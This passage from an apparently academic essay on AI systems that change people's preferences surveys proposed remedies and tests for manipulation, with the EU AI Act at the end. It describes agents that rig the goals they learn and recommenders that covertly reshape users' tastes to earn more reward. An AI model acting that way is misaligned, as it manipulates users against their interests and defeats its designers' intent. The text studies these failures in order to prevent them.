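Several earlier proposals, from 2020 to 2022, try to remove the incentive to change people instead of looking for an ideal objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while acting on what they have learned. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. She earns 10 points if she aims to be a banker, which is easy, and 1 point if she aims to be a doctor, which is hard. If her parents agree, she learns something by asking either of them. If her mother is certain to say banking and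 her father medicine, she chooses her own goal by choosing whom to ask, so she asks her mother for the higher score. She would do this even if asking her mother took a point off her score for either career, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

Learning is "uninfluenceable" when the right goal depends only on facts about the world, which the system can discover but not alter. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = sum, over possible worlds *μ*, of P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

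where *R* is a reward function the system might adopt and *h* is the full record of what it has done and observed. Its actions can affect how much it finds out about which world it is in, which is the last term. They can't affect which goal is right in that world.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker condition, "unriggable", which requires only that the system can't shift the average of the goals it expects to end up with. This doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the point if its own side loses. The chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the average doesn't change. The program will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

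In one experiment, simple agents were trained on a small grid to play a child who could ask either parent whether to go into banking or medicine. The mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would have said medicine, the ordinary agent learned not to ask, because it could then treat both careers as equally likely and go straight for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1, while an agent with uninfluenceable learning scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. The other agent walked farther to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

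Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by a change of target. If someone tells a system to maximise whatever goal will be in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the goal itself. If the target is the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the system on, writing a new one achieves nothing. Formally, the designer picks a default policy *π* and sets

P(*R* | *μ*) = sum, over records *h*, of P(*h* | *π*, *μ*) × P(*R* | *h*)

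so the right goal is the one the system would have learned by following *π*. For the woman in the example, the target becomes what she would have asked for if the service had never shown her Y. That is X, and making her love Y doesn't change it.

This method requires the designer to know a great deal. The system has to estimate what the user would have wanted without it, and there may be no evidence of that for someone who has used the service since she was twelve. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle most things in advance, including what counts as asking. The method also gives up a useful kind of correction. When a user sees the results and says this isn't what she meant, she is reacting to the system, so her complaint counts only as a clue to what she would have said without it. Finally,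 the method only keeps the system from changing the target. If the target is Derek's old ambition, the system can still make him miserable while pursuing it.

### Giving no credit for changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let preferences change but remove the reward for changing them. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, because it is hard to write down which ones a system should produce and easy to do harm by producing them on purpose. Ordinary training scores an action *a* by *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*a*</sub>), where *Z*<sub>*a*</sub> is how the person's preferences develop after *a*. Their path-specific objective replaces this with

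score = *U*(*a*, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>)

where *ā* is a default action. The system gets credit for everything *a* does, except what it gains by making her preferences different from what they would have been under *ā*.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether a system has an incentive to control something. The test is whether it would matter if the system could choose an action's effect on that thing separately from the action's other effects. Under ordinary training, the effect on the woman's preferences matters because it is worth 3.1 points over ten periods. Under the path-specific objective, it doesn't matter because only her default preferences enter the score. If the default is to supply X, supplying Y for ten periods scores 0.

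In a toy test, a robot heads for a melting ice cream. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent trained by Farquhar and colleagues calculates its score as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. For preferences, this flexibility is an advantage over the initial objective, because a system that starts each decision from the student's current taste would give her Russian novels once she wanted them. But it would exploit a change it had caused by accident just as readily.

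The designer has to specify how preferences would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how such preferences usually drift, or assume that the preferences stay the same. With more than one step, no experiment can check the designer's answer directly, because we would have to observe, in a single history, what *a* does to the rest of the world and what *ā* does to the same person's preferences. So the method depends on a simulation or on further assumptions.

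Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which in this simulation made them like it more. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if their preferences are what the researchers call "stable", meaning that side effects seldom do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

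A reading tutor trained this way could still find books that suit a child. But it would not be rewarded for giving her a love of reading, so she would acquire one only by luck.

### Charging for shifts

Side effects are the reason to penalise the change itself, whether or not the system gained by it. The simplest penalty charges an amount *λ* for every period in which a person's preferences differ from a baseline:

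score = total reward − *λ* × (number of periods away from the baseline)

The score for making the woman want Y is now 8.1 − 9*λ* over ten periods, which is less than 5.0 if *λ* is above about 0.34. A penalty of 0.4 per period is enough however long she uses the service. A single penalty at the moment of change would have to be larger the longer she uses it, exceeding 3.1 for ten periods and 39.1 for a hundred.

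The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the baseline is the student's preferences at sixteen, letting her taste mature and then serving it scores 7.0 − 5*λ*. Keeping her taste fixed on thrillers, if the system could do that, would score 5.0. Any penalty *λ* above 0.4 therefore gives the system a reason to stop her taste from maturing, much as the robot blocks the way to the onions.

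Carroll and colleagues tested penalties in their 2022 simulations of recommender systems. They used two baselines, the preferences users had at the start and those they would have had under a random feed. Recommenders with a penalty stayed significantly closer to these baselines than recommenders without one. Engineers of a real service can't look up users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also scored the recommenders using preferences estimated from behaviour. The estimates ranked the recommenders in the same order as the true preferences did.

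That is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a recommender before releasing it. But if the engineers are wrong about how people choose, the penalty may count shifts that never happened or miss ones that did. A random feed isn't neutral either, since preferences also drift under random recommendations. A penalty also treats a taste for Russian novels the same as a taste for conspiracy theories if both are equally far from the baseline. A company could exempt some changes from the penalty, but it would then be choosing again which preferences its users ought to have.

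### Looking less far ahead

Limiting the optimisation horizon is the easiest remedy to apply because it doesn't require a model of anyone's mind. It requires knowing how long each kind of influence takes to increase the system's reward, and no single horizon prevents them all. It does the most harm in services whose main purpose is planning. A language tutoring system that optimises only for the next exercise gets no reward for setting a dull drill that will make next month's conversations possible.

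It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses one video at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, as YouTube's did in 2016. Engineers deploy it, record what happens, retrain it on the new records and repeat. Each round improves the predictions and then the choices based on them, which is a standard way of solving a long-horizon problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will choose as if it had planned the whole session, although nobody trained it to plan.

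The same could happen to the woman who wants X. Suppose the recommender picks whichever item it predicts will lead to the most clicks over the next ten periods, and its records include a few people who happened to get Y early and kept getting it. In those records, users averaged 8.1 clicks after a first Y and 5.0 after a first X, so after retraining it starts new users on Y. Its engineers could truthfully say that it chooses only the next recommendation. They would have to check how many periods its score covers to find out whether it has an incentive to change people.

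## Can acceptable influence be told from manipulation?

A rule against ever changing what people want would also forbid music lessons, careers advice and psychotherapy. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The program is meant to change what the student believes, and would be useless if engineers removed its incentive to do so.

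Two invented cases can help compare the tests researchers have proposed. Nina is fourteen and finds string quartets boring. Her parents have signed her up for an automated music tutor, which shows her how the four parts answer one another and gets her to play some of them. By the end of the year she listens to quartets for pleasure. Omar watches long documentaries on a video service, which pays a good deal for them. Its feed gradually mixes in thirty-second clips that cost the service almost nothing, and by the end of the year he prefers the clips and finds documentaries slow. Both are happy with what they now get, and the records of their choices look alike, since each ignored something in January and chose it nearly every time in December.

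Most people would allow the tutor and object to the feed. The simplest explanation is that quartets are worth more than clips, but a company or regulator that relied on this would have to rank people's tastes. We can check whether a test implicitly depends on such a ranking by changing the example. Suppose the service's cheapest recordings are old performances of string quartets, and the feed trains Omar to want those.

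### Asking people which changes they accept

The most direct test is to ask people how they want their preferences to change. Franklin and colleagues hold that any ethics of preference change must consider people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They add "preference-change preferences", which concern how a preference is formed. For example, someone might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking with them but not by hypnosis.

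The mushroom example comes from *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, by Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. They object to remedies that only penalise shifts in preference or remove the incentive to cause them, because users welcome some shifts. They also think a service can fail someone by preserving tastes he wants to change.

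One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and get her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The feed might have to tell Omar that watching clips every evening will probably make him lose patience with documentaries, and he would probably decline. But Nina might decline her lessons too, since quartets bore her and she can't yet see why anyone would want to like them.

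We could appeal instead to something more general that Nina wants, such as being good at music. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, for example, but not her wish to be healthy. Yet Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, and a bored teenager's wish to be musical may be very weak.

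Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users both before and after a change. A company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its service next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Omar would approve afterwards, so the later question alone doesn't protect him. Requiring approval both times would rule out the feed, but also any lesson that a pupil dreaded beforehand. The company would also write the questions, and it has an interest in the answers. It could describe the same change as losing patience with documentaries or as discovering quick, lively videos.

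Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a deeper problem: a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then get their consent honestly. The feed might spend a month showing Omar videos that mock people who sit through three-hour documentaries, then ask whether he would like to become less patient with such films. Voorhoeve met the same difficulty in trying to measure welfare.

Nobody knows how easy this would be, but we can work out when the service would gain from it. Over ten periods, the service earns 5.0 if it leaves the woman who wants X alone and 8.1 if it converts her to wanting Y. Suppose it must first spend *k* periods, earning nothing, on winning her consent. Converting her then earns 0.9(9 − *k*), which is 7.2 if *k* is 1 and 5.4 if *k* is 3. If *k* is 4 or more, the service does better to leave her alone. The longer she uses the service, the more time it can spend persuading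 her and still earn more than it would by leaving her alone.

A designer could hold people to the meta-preferences they had when they signed up. That would protect Omar, but it would also bind a user who signed up at fourteen to what she thought was worth wanting at that age. Or the designer could ask people how they want their meta-preferences to change, but a service could influence those answers too.

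### Looking at how the change came about

The researcher Nora Ammann instead calls a change in someone's values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the person ends up valuing. In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He listens closely for several weeks, goes to more concerts and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it because she joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up loving the same music, so its worth can't explain why we object only to what happened to Elsa.

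Ammann suggests that the main difference is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is happening. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas the cult worked by weakening Elsa's ability to leave. Self-determination is a matter of degree. In another of Ammann's examples, which she judges ambiguous, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender keeps serving videos about it. Finley could stop watching, but never set out to learn about jazz, and the company chose the videos for its own profit.

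Philosophical accounts of autonomy mostly ask whether a fully formed desire is a person's own. Ammann's test can apply while the desire is still forming, when someone could do something about it. But if we count only the freedom to stop, the test gives the awkward result that Omar determined more of his change than Nina did of hers. He is an adult who can close the app whenever he likes, while she didn't choose her lessons, didn't know she would like quartets, and can't stop without her parents' permission. Ammann presents her account as provisional and names parenting and education as cases to test it on.

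The best reply is that people can redirect a change only if they notice it. Nina knows what the lessons are for and can complain about them. Omar doesn't know that his taste is moving, so being free to leave helps him little. The tutor also works differently from the feed. Franklin and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer activities they find easier, and that their surroundings affect both what they can do and what they choose. The tutor makes Nina better at hearing what happens in a quartet, and she can use that ability to decide that a particular quartet is dull, whereas the feed mainly changes what Omar comes across.

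The feed serves Omar old quartets because they are cheap. If he listens closely, learns to follow the parts and comes to love them, his change resembles Daniel's, even though the company cared only about its costs. A test of the process should allow this change, though some readers will find that too lenient. If he only gets used to having quartets on in the background, the test should treat him much as it treats Finley.

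A different objection is that people sometimes knowingly give up the power to turn back. Someone might sensibly cross a hanging bridge even though she can't safely stop or turn back halfway. Similarly, a person might enter a clinic that won't let her leave for a month, or tell her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, as Alice did. If a change is legitimate only when the person can redirect it throughout, the changes these people chose are not legitimate.

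Ammann takes this objection seriously, and the natural fix is to count the decision to bind oneself as part of self-determination. But then the cellist's freely chosen lighthouse pill would also be acceptable, and so might any influence Omar agreed to by ticking a box when he joined. The fix therefore needs limits, for instance that the person understands what she is agreeing to and regains the power to reverse it. The clinic's patient regains that power after a month, but the cellist may never regain it, because she will no longer want an antidote even if one exists.

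Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes block good outcomes. For example, it would generally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world opposed to war. She prefers this to giving up on legitimacy, which she thinks would risk something much worse.

### Looking at the system

We can examine whatever is influencing the person instead of asking about the person herself. Carroll and colleagues find four marks of manipulation in existing definitions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't claim all four are necessary. The table applies the four marks to the tutor and the original feed.

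| Mark | Nina's tutor | Omar's feed | Can researchers measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change the person | Yes | Yes | Often, with access to how engineers trained the system |
| Intent | Yes, if it plans lessons for their later effect | Only if it picks clips for their later effect | Partly, by experiments on the system |
| Covertness | Low | High | Poorly |
| Harm | Probably none | Disputed | Only after deciding what to compare with and whose preferences count |

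Researchers can look for an incentive to influence someone by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, like the path Kasirzadeh and Evans traced from recommendations to reward. But a tutor rewarded for a pupil's progress has an incentive to influence the pupil, just as the feed has an incentive to influence Omar, so finding an incentive isn't enough to identify manipulation. The diagram also depends on how researchers separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. And it can miss manipulation that a chatbot has copied from novels and websites in its training data, since the chatbot can do this without being rewarded for it.

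Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This doesn't imply that it has a mind. To look for intent, engineers could retrain the feed on simulated viewers whose tastes never change, a comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans also use to define user tampering. If the retrained feed no longer pushed clips early on, the original had probably been pushing them for later gains. But a good tutor would also change its lessons for a pupil who couldn't learn, so the test would flag the tutor too. It would miss a feed that always picked the clip most likely to be clicked next, even though that feed might shift Omar's taste by accident.

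Covertness separates the two cases better. Carroll and colleagues think that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, and that someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. On this view, a person must be at least partly unaware to be manipulated, but it is unclear what they must be unaware of. Omar may know that a program picks his videos without knowing what its engineers trained it to do, and the engineers themselves may not know what it has learned. Researchers could ask him whether the feed has been changing his taste, but people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. A sentence buried in the terms of service would technically inform him of the influence without helping him notice it.

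Using harm as the test raises the questions about well-being again. Suppose the feed harms Omar if he would have been better off without it. On the simple score he is better off with it, because he now gets what he wants more often. A theory that judged him worse off would still need a baseline, and choosing one is as hard here as it was for penalties on shifts. Carroll and colleagues add that a person's tastes or politics might have become more extreme on their own, so what would have happened anyway isn't automatically harmless.

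The incentive is the easiest sign of manipulation to establish, but the tutor and the feed both have it. They differ in covertness and perhaps in harm, which are much harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues also compare ways of running such studies. Researchers can send simulated users to a real service, which shows what the feed serves but not how it affects people. Studying real users would reveal more, but companies have little reason to allow it and the effects may take months to appear.

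It may be more practical to measure how much a company could change people. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann discusses "performative power", which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2022 as a measure of how much a firm that runs an algorithmic system can change a population of participants. The more of this power a firm has, the more it can gain by steering people towards behaviour that profits it. The measure can't identify manipulation, because a tutor with ten million pupils would also score highly, but it could help a regulator decide which firms to examine. Carroll and colleagues similarly recommend making systems easier to audit and understand now, without waiting for an agreed definition of manipulation.

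### Judging a system by its role

Nina's tutor was supposed to interest her in music, but nobody asked for Omar's feed to make him impatient. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, instead of aiming to satisfy its user's preferences. The system would still learn what each user wants, but would use this information as a good tutor or assistant should.

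Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think engineers already do some of this, because people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless rather than what they would like for themselves. They suggest that a general assistant should account for its uncertainty about what a person wants, and leave hard choices to her while helping her understand them. It should respect her values and other people's, and let her values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them.

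This gives the expected answer about the tutor, and about the feed if we think a feed's job is to help people find what they came for. But the company could describe the job as introducing people to new kinds of entertainment, and then retraining Omar's taste sounds more like good service. The standard for assistants has a similar gap. It permits values to grow only in "acceptable" ways, so to apply it we must still say which ways are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann's work here.

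Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify a risk in assistants that handle many kinds of request. Suppose an assistant scores 0.5 for helping with a thesis and 0.9 for writing a birthday poem. If it maximises its total score over all requests, it gains by persuading people to ask for more poems. They propose that the assistant not rank histories in which people make different requests against each other. It would then try to do each job well, but would have no reason to prefer one sequence of jobs to another. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale. The proposal also wouldn't obviously help Omar, because he always asks for something good to watch and only his idea of what is good changes.

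Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, deal directly with changes of that kind. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values. Their system would try to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- It may cause only limited conflict between the layers.
- The person, looking back at the end, must not regret too much of what happened.
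- It may move her preferences only so far and so fast.
- It must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Omar's feed breaks the rule about conflict if he still thinks of himself as someone who watches serious films. But the feed could remove the conflict by changing how he thinks of himself. He has no regrets at the end, and Arneson would have none after taking his pill. The feed also gave Omar no false information.

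The limit on influence compares a person's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and caps the total difference:

sum, over times *t*, of the distance between her expected preferences at *t* with the system and with the baseline ≤ *B*

Suppose Nina's interest in quartets, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four successive checks, and *B* is 5. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor. If a human tutor would have brought her to 1, 2, 4 and 6, the differences add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the automated tutor passes. If the baseline is no lessons, which would have left her at 1, the total is 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 and the automated tutor fails. Suppose Omar's taste for clips rises by the same amounts. His feed fails against a newest-first feed that would have left him at 1, but passes against a competitor that would have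 retrained him almost as fast.

A more promising test is whether the influence keeps options open. Nina can now enjoy quartets as well as the music she liked before, while Omar can no longer sit through a documentary. Kanwal and Tran worry that a feed of short, stimulating content might shorten people's attention spans. The test doesn't require ranking quartets above clips, and the feed of old quartets would pass if Omar kept his patience for films. But serious training can close options too, as when a musician can no longer bear the pop songs she grew up with. The test also assumes that being able to enjoy more things is good for people, whether or not they want to, which brings it close to Sen's capability approach. Kanwal and Tran can accept this because their idea of well-being includes objective goods as well as satisfied preferences.

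### Who sets the standards

Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and the size of *B*, and say that such choices are partly moral. They also note that leaving people alone is sometimes the wrong baseline, for instance when addiction or discrimination has already shaped what people want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, ideally on terms nobody could reasonably reject. For Nina's tutor, that might include pupils, parents, teachers and the company. Where actual agreement is impossible, they would use the standards people would hypothetically agree on. They expect people to agree more easily on a few rules for tutors than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

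The negotiators' own preferences may come from the systems they are regulating. If most of the public had come to love clips as Omar did, they might see nothing wrong with a feed that trains people to love them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving more say to the people a system affects most, since they often know most about its harms. That works for harms people notice, but Omar is the most affected by his feed and has no complaint. Hypothetical agreement could help if we ask what people would accept before knowing which tastes a service would give them. Someone would still have to work out the answer for them, and without real negotiations that will often be the company.

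### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal limit on manipulation. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5, which banned subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The Act as adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies when distorting behaviour is either the aim or the effect. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

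So a company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. In financial regulation, Carroll and colleagues note, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The European Act also allows for the kind of influence that the tutor and the therapist have. Under its recitals, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

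The rule is about decisions, so it covers a changed desire only through the decisions that desire leads to. By December, Omar picks clips that he would not have picked if the feed had not changed his taste. But each time he knows what he is choosing and likes it, so it is hard to argue that anything has impaired his ability to make an informed decision. A lawyer could reply that the impairment happened earlier, while the feed was changing his taste without his knowledge. She would then have to show that the feed used a manipulative technique and that an evening of clips does him significant harm.

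The law might do more about a chatbot that acted like Arneson's pill, secretly turning him over several months from his marriage to a life of reading science. Article 5 counts harm to other people as well as to the person whose behaviour the system distorts. If a court accepted that the chatbot had impaired Arneson's decision to leave, it could count Sam's loss without first deciding whether Arneson was worse off.
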